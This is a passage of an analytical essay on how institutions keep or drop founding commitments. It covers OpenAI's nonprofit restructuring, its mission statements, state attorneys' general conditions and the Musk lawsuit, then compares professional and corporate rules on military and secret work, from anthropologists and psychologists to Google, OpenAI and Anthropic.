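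The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they would have no company to govern if its staff left. The 2019 structure had made this more likely, because employees held stakes whose value would fall if the company collapsed. Many also admired Altman, and the board gave them little explanation of what he had done. Employees could have signed the letter threatening to quit to protect their stakes or out of loyalty to Altman, so it is unclear from the signatures how much the money mattered.

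The board's stated reason was about honesty, and the board did not accuse Altman of putting profit before the mission. Testimony in 2026 may help explain what it meant. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no."

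### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company restructured so that investors could own shares without a cap on profits (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). OpenAI published its plan that December. According to Wikipedia, the plan would turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, remove the profit cap and end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange and use them to fund charitable work in areas such as science and education.

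OpenAI's leaders argued that they needed the change to attract more investment, and that it would serve the mission better. They had made the first argument in 2017, about smaller sums. The second reversed their position of 2019, when they had said that the nonprofit's control and the profit cap let them take investors' money without giving up the mission. By the time they presented the plan to the public, they had already accepted money on condition that they restructure, so they were no longer deciding freely.

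Former employees and other critics responded in April 2025 with *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, whose name comes from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. They argued that control over how AGI is developed was central to the charity's purpose, so giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. A richer charity could do good by funding schools or laboratories, but on this view that was not the work its donors had paid for. In May, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

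### The mission in the tax filings

OpenAI has had to describe its mission to the US tax authorities every year. Willison (2026) compared these filings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and noted that the authorities can use mission statements to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What the mission statement contained | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
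| 2016–17 | Advance digital intelligence for the good of "humanity as a whole," without having to earn a financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely; openly share plans and capabilities | First version |
| 2018–19 | The same goals | OpenAI dropped the sentence about working as part of a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | The same goals | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" |
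| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | OpenAI would now develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022–23 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | OpenAI added "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | OpenAI dropped safety, the wide distribution of benefits and the words about financial return |

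In an essay carried by Claims Journal (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, saw the removal of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety. Ebrahim warned that the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by Gioino, said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal."

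Ebrahim's concern about accountability is reasonable, but the absence of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI's intentions changed. Gioino reports that the word had been in every earlier filing, but in the texts reprinted in the same article it appears only in 2022 and 2023. The versions before 2022 did refer to safe AI. The new sentence is also nearly identical to wording in OpenAI's 2018 Charter and 2020 certificate.

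The words about financial return are more significant, because OpenAI kept them in its filings for 2019 through 2023, when it already had investors expecting a return. It removed them in its *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the company completed its restructuring.

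## How regulators and courts review a nonprofit's conversion

OpenAI could not complete its restructuring on its own. A state attorney general can ask a court to stop an American charity from becoming a business or moving its main assets into one. Attorneys general in two states negotiated with OpenAI for a year, then let the restructuring go ahead with conditions. Elon Musk's lawsuit failed to stop it because a jury found that he had sued too late.

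### Why the attorney general speaks for the public

The beneficiary of a private trust can sue a trustee who misuses its money. A charity holds its assets on similar terms, as a charitable trust, and the law requires it to use them for the public purpose for which people gave them. But no particular person is entitled to the benefit, so no beneficiary can sue. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for enforcing the charity's duty, and the American states gave the same job to their own attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity."

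Delaware and California had authority over OpenAI, Delaware because OpenAI is incorporated there and California under a statute on charitable trustees. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) applies that statute to OpenAI as an out-of-state nonprofit that does business or holds assets in California.

An attorney general who reviews a conversion looks first at whether the assets will still serve the purpose for which people gave them. The law makes a nonprofit's purpose hard to change. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, said that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct (Meyer, 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). OpenAI therefore had good reason to keep its mission statement and change its structure.

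Control matters because a charity may have promised to run something itself, and money cannot make up for breaking that promise, as Not For Private Gain argued about OpenAI.

The attorney general also checks that the charity receives fair value. Fair value for a company includes a control premium, the extra amount a buyer would pay for the power to make decisions. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that the premium for OpenAI was at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. OpenAI rejected the offer, but Meyer pointed out that the attorneys general could use it as a minimum price.

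An attorney general who is satisfied with a conversion need only decline to sue. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection," and California agreed in its memorandum not to object. Neither is a ruling that the conversion was lawful.

Donors usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's promises. Their gifts belong to the charity, so a donor who dislikes how the charity uses the money has normally lost no property. Courts also do not want a charity to face lawsuits from thousands of donors. The exceptions are mainly donors who attached written conditions to a gift. In 2001, a New York court let the widow of R. Brinkley Smithers sue a hospital over his gift for an alcoholism treatment center, although the attorney general was already involved. Such cases are rare, so in practice enforcement depends on whether the attorney general is willing to act.

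### OpenAI's bargain with the two states

Jennings opened the Delaware review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. She wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, and the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

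On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, which the Delaware Department of Justice attributes to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI still wanted to change how it was financed. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent on 15 May, OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, OpenAI also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's role in its governance.

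OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27 percent, worth $135 billion. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced on behalf of OpenAI's board that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. He gave no timetable for the spending.

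The new shares have no cap on profits, so the nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps of 2019. To see what the change is worth, suppose the caps added up to $300 billion and the nonprofit received only what exceeded them. (I.e., ignore dilution and any smaller payments due to the nonprofit.)

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent of the shares |
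|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |

The Foundation does better with shares than under the profit caps if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders said AGI might make it. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within fifteen years, which reduces the loss. Altman said the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Obsolete replied that the caps only matter if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors who insisted on removing them must have thought this possible. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a limit of 100 times the investment hardly restricted fundraising. OpenAI's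 investors evidently disagreed, since SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion once the caps were set to be removed.

### The conditions

Delaware attached eight conditions to its statement, and California's memorandum covers the same ground in more detail.

| Subject | Delaware's condition | What California's memorandum adds |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts as long as the nonprofit holds its special "Class N" shares; its board decides whether ever to give them up |
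| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and follows the OpenAI Charter | The company cannot change its mission clause without the nonprofit's written approval |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | The rule stands in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | A contract gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety |
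| The committee's chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers | The state must get advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Access to technology | The nonprofit can use the company's research, models and staff | The company provides reasonable help free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement |
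| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board | Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties |
| Notice to the state | The attorney general hears in advance of significant changes in governance | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission, a cut in its special rights, or a move out of California |

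The company also agreed to publish yearly reports on progress toward its mission and to have its senior staff meet regularly with California officials. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

The conditions on safety are the strongest, because they name a body, give it a power and specify what the company's directors must ignore. The conditions on control depend more on trust. The nonprofit's board can give up its special shares, and with them the power to appoint directors. The attorney general would have three weeks to examine the plan and go to court, since the memorandum gives California notice but no veto. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's information and representations in agreeing not to object, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

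Critics focused on who would use these powers. At the time of the deal, the nonprofit's and the company's boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete that this overlap seriously weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors, since they would be dismissing themselves. Hedley welcomed the rule on safety decisions and the committee's power to halt a release. California also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Watchdog groups say that three of the directors the board counts as independent run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its success.

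In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, though it lasted less than a week. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal envisioned a fairly active role for the safety committee but said much depended on who served on it and how active they were.

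In response, Attorney General Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI adheres to its mission, and Attorney General Jennings said both offices had a continuing duty to hold it to its responsibilities, especially on safety. Todor Markov, another former employee, saw some merit in this. The nonprofit's directors still owe a legal duty to the mission, so an attorney general can act if they neglect it. This is an advantage over the original plan, which would have made the nonprofit a charity with shares in a company it did not run. But officials would have to notice a breach from outside, and the company holds most of the evidence.

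Obsolete's more basic legal objection is that the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI showed it would advance the mission better than the existing structure did. Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum contains such a finding. They record that OpenAI accepted conditions, as one would expect from a negotiation. The attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI had become a large employer. Its executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company might leave California, though Altman later said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to leave. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue OpenAI brings to the state, and its first condition keeps the headquarters there. These concerns have nothing to do with humanity as a whole, whose interests the attorneys general were supposed to represent.

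### Musk v. Altman

Musk had to persuade a court that he was an exception to the rule against lawsuits by donors. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while his case was pending. She dismissed his claim of self-dealing by OpenAI's directors because neither he nor his co-plaintiff, the former director Shivon Zilis, was still involved in OpenAI. She let him pursue his claim that his gifts had created a charitable trust between him and the founders, and indicated that if they had, she would be inclined to stop the nonprofit from losing control.

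Musk had signed no contract with OpenAI and attached no written terms to his gifts, so he relied on emails. The judge called his chance of success "a toss-up." She also noted that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation dedicated it exclusively to charitable purposes. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, compared a donor to a parent who cannot decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. The comparison is less persuasive for a charity than for an ordinary recipient of a gift, because the law restricts what a charity may do with its money. Tewari's point is that the donor may not be the one who can enforce that restriction.

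In January 2026 the judge sent the case to trial, after what Bloomberg called OpenAI's and Microsoft's last chance to avoid one. Such an order means that the facts are in dispute and that a jury could reasonably find for either side.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. He asked the court to remove Altman from the board, undo the for-profit structure and make the defendants pay $150 billion to charity. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions, that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that he had known about the plans for a company. The evidence included the 2017 negotiations and Brockman's private notes.

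On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so he needed to show that the harm occurred, or that he discovered it, after about August 2021. By then OpenAI had been running a capped-profit company for two years, and Altman had sent Musk a draft of its announcement in advance.

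The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether the founders enriched themselves unlawfully. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) concluded that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

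A time limit on lawsuits is especially hard on donors when an organization changes in steps. In 2019 the nonprofit still controlled the company, so a donor who sued then would have had trouble identifying the harm. The jury found that by 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end that control, the time limit had already passed. Musk also attributed the result to timing, writing that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He called the verdict a "calendar technicality," which understates it, since the judge said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

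Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have known is a finding of fact, which appeals courts seldom overturn. Even if he won on this point, he would still have to prove the trust and the breach.

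With the trial over, OpenAI could prepare to sell shares to the public. Wehner reported on 8 June that OpenAI had filed confidential papers with the securities regulator but had not settled on a date (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out 2026, telling *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Brockman said in November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A listing would test the safety conditions, because the public would then own shares in a company whose directors must sometimes disregard shareholders' returns.

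### Blue Cross of California, .org and edX

Several California groups wanted Bonta to treat OpenAI as the state had treated Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold part of it on the stock market. The nonprofit parent still existed, so it could argue it had not converted and owed nothing to charity. Consumer groups and state legislators objected, and when Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, it had to fund two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The foundations received stock worth more than $3 billion, according to CalMatters.

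OpenAI's nonprofit also remained above a for-profit subsidiary and ended up with a large block of stock. But the Blue Cross foundations were separate from the insurer and could sell their shares, spend the money on health and criticize the industry, while the OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with the company. In return, it keeps a say over safety. The Blue Cross foundations did not need a similar role because their purpose was to improve health in California rather than supervise an insurer. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits, wanted an independent body to hold OpenAI's charitable assets. That would have done more to resolve the conflicts of interest than to settle who controls AGI.

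ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees internet domain names, used its contract with the .org registry to stop the registry's sale. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open internet access, owned the Public Interest Registry, the nonprofit that runs the .org addresses used by many charities. In November 2019 it agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The Internet Society argued that an endowment of this size would give it steadier income than the registry's yearly profits. Charities feared higher prices and less protection from censorship, especially as the limit on .org price increases had ended a few months earlier.

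ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, could refuse a change of control under its contract with the registry. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN, itself a California charity, urging it to reject the sale, and it did so on 30 April. ICANN objected to replacing a registry that had a public-interest mission with one that would answer to investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would have to carry. Ethos had offered to limit price increases and create a council to protect free expression, but ICANN did not think this was enough.

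ICANN could refuse consent without proving that the Internet Society had breached a trust or waiting for harm. It refused, and the Internet Society kept the registry. Nobody outside OpenAI held a comparable veto on behalf of the public. Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, but it was negotiating for its own stake. If a founder wants a promise to last, giving an independent body a contractual veto seems more useful than relying on donors to sue.

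Harvard and MIT sold edX without such resistance. They had founded it as a nonprofit in 2012, with $30 million each, to put university courses online for free. In June 2021 they announced that 2U, a company that builds online degrees for universities, would buy it for $800 million. The universities argued that commercial competitors were attracting more investment than a nonprofit could. OpenAI had made the same argument in 2019. The proceeds went to a nonprofit run by the two universities, later named Axim Collaborative, which funds work on access to education and looks after Open edX, the free software that runs the course platform. 2U promised to keep a free way to take the courses.

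2U had heavy debts, partly from buying edX, and filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. Its lenders took it over. The charity did not lose its $800 million, because 2U had paid in cash, but Harvard and MIT no longer had any control over the platform. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has kept some control, but most of its wealth is in shares of the company it supervises, so halting a release could cost it billions. The company's directors will know this, even though the conditions forbid them to weigh it in safety decisions.

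### What changed after hospitals and insurers converted

Enough hospitals have converted for researchers to compare them. In a 2014 study in *JAMA*, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha followed 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010, and 631 similar hospitals that did not. They compared changes in the two groups over the same years to separate the effects of conversion from trends affecting all hospitals. Profit margins improved by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals, compared with 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, did not rise relative to the comparison group, and the converted hospitals did not begin to treat fewer poor or minority patients.

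This is reassuring about quality, but it fits poorly with Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which a founder who converts delivers worse quality. It does fit the part of the model in which most of the gain comes from taking the surplus as cash. But the government sets Medicare's prices, so a study of Medicare patients could not have shown hospitals using their new status to charge more.

In a 2019 study, Harvard economist Leemore Dafny examined prices in 28 local markets across 11 states where Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers had converted. Where the converted insurer had a substantial market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums after the conversion. More people in those places enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for the poor, which suggests that some could no longer afford private cover. Dafny concluded that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to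 use their market power.

Neither study shows what would happen to a research laboratory that converted. Hospitals and insurers kept selling the same service after converting, and researchers could measure deaths and premiums. A laboratory's founding commitment usually concerns things that are harder to measure, such as which problems it works on, what it publishes and how long it waits before a release. Dafny's finding probably applies better than the hospital results, because a leading AI company or a registry with exclusive rights to .org has market power that a single hospital often lacks. For openness, the closest evidence is Heidi Williams's study of Celera. But Celera was a company from the start, so the study measures the effect of restricting data, not of changing legal form.

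## Accepting military and secret work

Attorneys general can seldom enforce a promise to stay out of military work. Such promises usually appear in a professional association's code or on a company's web page, where members or executives can rewrite them. Most objectors are members or employees, who can vote, publish what they know or resign.

Military work and secret work differ, since a scientist can do open research for an army or secret research for a food company. American anthropologists, who have changed their position several times, banned secret work but not military work.

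### The anthropologists' rule against secret research

In December 1919 Franz Boas, the leading anthropologist in the United States, wrote in a letter published in *The Nation* that at least four anthropologists, whom he did not name, had spied for the American government during the war while posing as researchers. He said they had "prostituted science by using it as a cover for their activities as spies." He accepted that a soldier or diplomat might deceive people for his country, but thought a scientist's purpose was to serve the truth. He also expected foreign governments to distrust every visiting researcher from then on.

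Ten days later the council of the American Anthropological Association censured Boas by 20 votes to 10. It resolved that his letter was unjustified and did not represent the association's opinion. Boas had opposed America's entry into the war, and his critics thought he was using his scientific standing for politics and putting colleagues abroad at risk. The council did not investigate whether the spying had happened. The historian David Price later identified the men as agents of naval intelligence and found that some had voted for the censure. The association had no written rule on secrecy, so Boas could appeal only to custom, and most of the council put loyalty to country and colleagues first.

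By the late 1960s many members had changed their minds. In 1965 the Army had cancelled Project Camelot, a study of how revolutions start and how to prevent them, after an outcry in Chile. In 1970 antiwar students published papers showing that American anthropologists had advised the government on defeating insurgents in Thailand. The next year the association adopted principles that put the interests of the people anthropologists study first and ruled out "secret reports or debriefings of any kind." Supporters argued that villagers cannot protect themselves against a report they never see, and that nobody can check its accuracy. Opponents feared a political purge. A committee under Margaret Mead concluded that the anthropologists in Thailand had done ordinary applied work and criticized the colleagues who had accused them in public. Members rejected the committee's report in November 1971.

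In 1990 members loosened the rule, mainly because universities had too few posts and many anthropologists worked for companies and agencies that owned whatever their employees wrote. Supporters argued that the old code made ordinary employment unethical. The new code dropped the ban on secret research and let anthropologists agree to confidential reports in their terms of employment. Gerald Berreman of Berkeley, who had defended the 1971 rule, complained that the association was trading ethics for "realism" and putting employers ahead of the people studied. Supporters had based their case on consultancy, but the new wording also allowed secret work for the military.

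The Army tested that wording with its Human Terrain System, which from 2007 sent social scientists with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan to advise commanders on local society. Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who helped design it, argued that officers who understood the people around them would kill fewer of them. The association's executive board disapproved, reasoning that people cannot freely refuse an interview with an armed patrol, that the Army might use their answers to choose targets, and that anthropologists everywhere would come under suspicion. Boas had made the last argument in 1919, and the association's members had voted in 2005 to withdraw its censure of him.

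At the 2007 annual meeting, members asked the board to restore the 1971 language. The code they approved in February 2009 only partly met this request, because a full ban on secrecy would again have condemned ordinary confidential consulting. Under the new code, anthropologists should not share results with others while withholding them from the people they studied, but they may keep secrets to protect those people. An anthropologist may therefore hide the location of a sacred site from looters, but may not give a brigade a report on a village and withhold it from the villagers. This rule is better than the 1971 rule, which treated both kinds of secrecy alike. But the association does not license anthropologists, and the Army also hired social scientists from other fields for the program, which ran until 2014.

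### The psychologists' policy on interrogation

The American Psychological Association settled its policy on military work with much less open debate. After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay, and two psychologists designed the CIA's harsh interrogation program, which included waterboarding. In June 2005 the association convened a task force on ethics and national security, which concluded over one weekend that psychologists could properly assist interrogations and would help keep them "safe, legal, ethical, and effective." Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. Within days the board adopted the conclusions as an emergency measure, before they could go to a vote of the council of representatives, which normally decides such matters.

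Supporters argued that a psychologist can notice when interrogators are drifting into abuse and stop them. Critics replied that the psychologist's presence made abuse look respectable. Jean Maria Arrigo, one of the task force's civilian members, publicly criticized how it had operated. In 2008 the association's members voted in a referendum to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violate international law, unless they worked for the detainees, but the association did not make this an enforceable part of its ethics code.

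In 2014 the journalist James Risen published a book accusing the association's officials of working with the government on the policy. The board hired David Hoffman, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Hoffman read the officials' emails and interviewed well over a hundred people. In July 2015 he concluded that the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had colluded with the Pentagon to write guidelines that restricted interrogators no more than the Pentagon's own rules did. They had coordinated the wording with an Army psychologist while presenting the task force as independent.

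Hoffman thought the officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, a large employer of psychologists, and also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. He found no evidence that they knew of the CIA's program, but he thought they had avoided finding out. His account is more credible because, unlike the two sides in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he had no case of his own to win, and his published findings damaged the association he worked for.

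Still, emails show what officials did more clearly than why they did it, and Hoffman could not compel anyone to testify. Several of the people he named sued for defamation, arguing that he had ignored Pentagon rules that already forbade abuse. If they are right, guidelines that matched those rules were less lax than he implied, though that would not excuse hiding the coordination from members. In August 2015 the council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations.

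### Google's list of 2018

Google's employees had more leverage than the members of an association because the company depended on their work. In 2017, Google began supplying software that identified objects in drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon program. Its managers expected trouble, and Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business, advised colleagues to avoid mentioning AI "at ALL COSTS" when they announced the contract, according to emails later published by the *New York Times*.

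Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the project. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. In May, about a dozen employees resigned according to Gizmodo, or dozens according to Kelleher. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

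On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles and called them "concrete standards." Google undertook not to design or deploy four kinds of AI:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance that breaks international norms;
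- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law.

Pichai added that Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. In their letter, the employees had asked for a broader promise that Google would never build "warfare technology." Software that labels objects in drone video can be described as intelligence analysis, so Google could perhaps have renewed Maven under the list that the protest produced. Pichai also did not say how anyone would hold the company to the principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out.

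Google did lose some business because of the list. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. By the end of 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion. The list was still in force, but Google was selling the Pentagon general computing services, whose main purpose is not to injure people.

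According to a 2024 report in *Time*, the leaders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had obtained an older promise from Google never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. The companies did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was a binding condition or only an assurance. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, asked the company to end its contracts with military organizations, but they had no published agreement to cite. The founders who had obtained the promise were best placed to insist on it, but one of them, Demis Hassabis, helped to announce its end.

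### The list disappears

Google removed the list from its principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained why in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks for developing it safely. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI, and Hassabis and Manyika believed that democracies should lead. They concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

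Of these reasons, only the argument about democracies bears directly on weapons. The spread of AI is as good a reason for firm limits as for loose ones. The framework Hassabis and Manyika named, from the American standards agency NIST, helps companies manage risks but forbids no uses. Competition between states does support helping democratic armies, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop its pledge on surveillance, which had excluded only surveillance that broke international norms. Hassabis and Manyika did not name any worthwhile project that the list had prevented, or mention that Google had removed it.

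Google replaced the list with promises of "appropriate human oversight," due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The promises keep much of the old wording on surveillance and human rights in a vaguer form, but nothing replaced the ban on weapons.

The timing suggested another motive. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), a news agency report, noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier and that Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. When the agency asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the same post. Six days before removing the list, Google had called on industry and government, in *AI and security* (2025), to work together to maintain America's lead in AI and strengthen national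 security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, accused Google in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) of breaking its promise and urged it to put preventing harm ahead of profit.

Military contracts followed quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. That December it made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, listed Google among eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). The public learned more only because The Intercept sued for the records. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle,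 2026) uses them to describe close ties between the military and all four companies that won agreements in 2025.

Google's staff objected again, with less effect than in 2018. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner describes fighting the Pentagon deal from inside. He says senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and then it quietly signed. By his account, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed," although they had changed in February 2025. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June 2026. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that she left over current military contracts, not speculative dangers of AI.

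The 2018 protest targeted one small contract, which Google could drop at little cost. By 2026 the company had larger military agreements and no longer had a published list for its employees to cite.

### OpenAI's edit of January 2024

OpenAI removed its own ban a year before Google. Until January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The new version dropped those words but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI did not announce the change, and The Intercept reported it two days later. The company then said it had wanted clearer rules, and Anna Makanju, an executive, said the blanket ban had led people to think it excluded worthwhile projects such as cybersecurity. An exception for cybersecurity would have solved that problem, but OpenAI removed the general ban instead. By December it was working with the weapons maker Anduril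 on defenses against drones.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never refused to work for the armed forces. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding.

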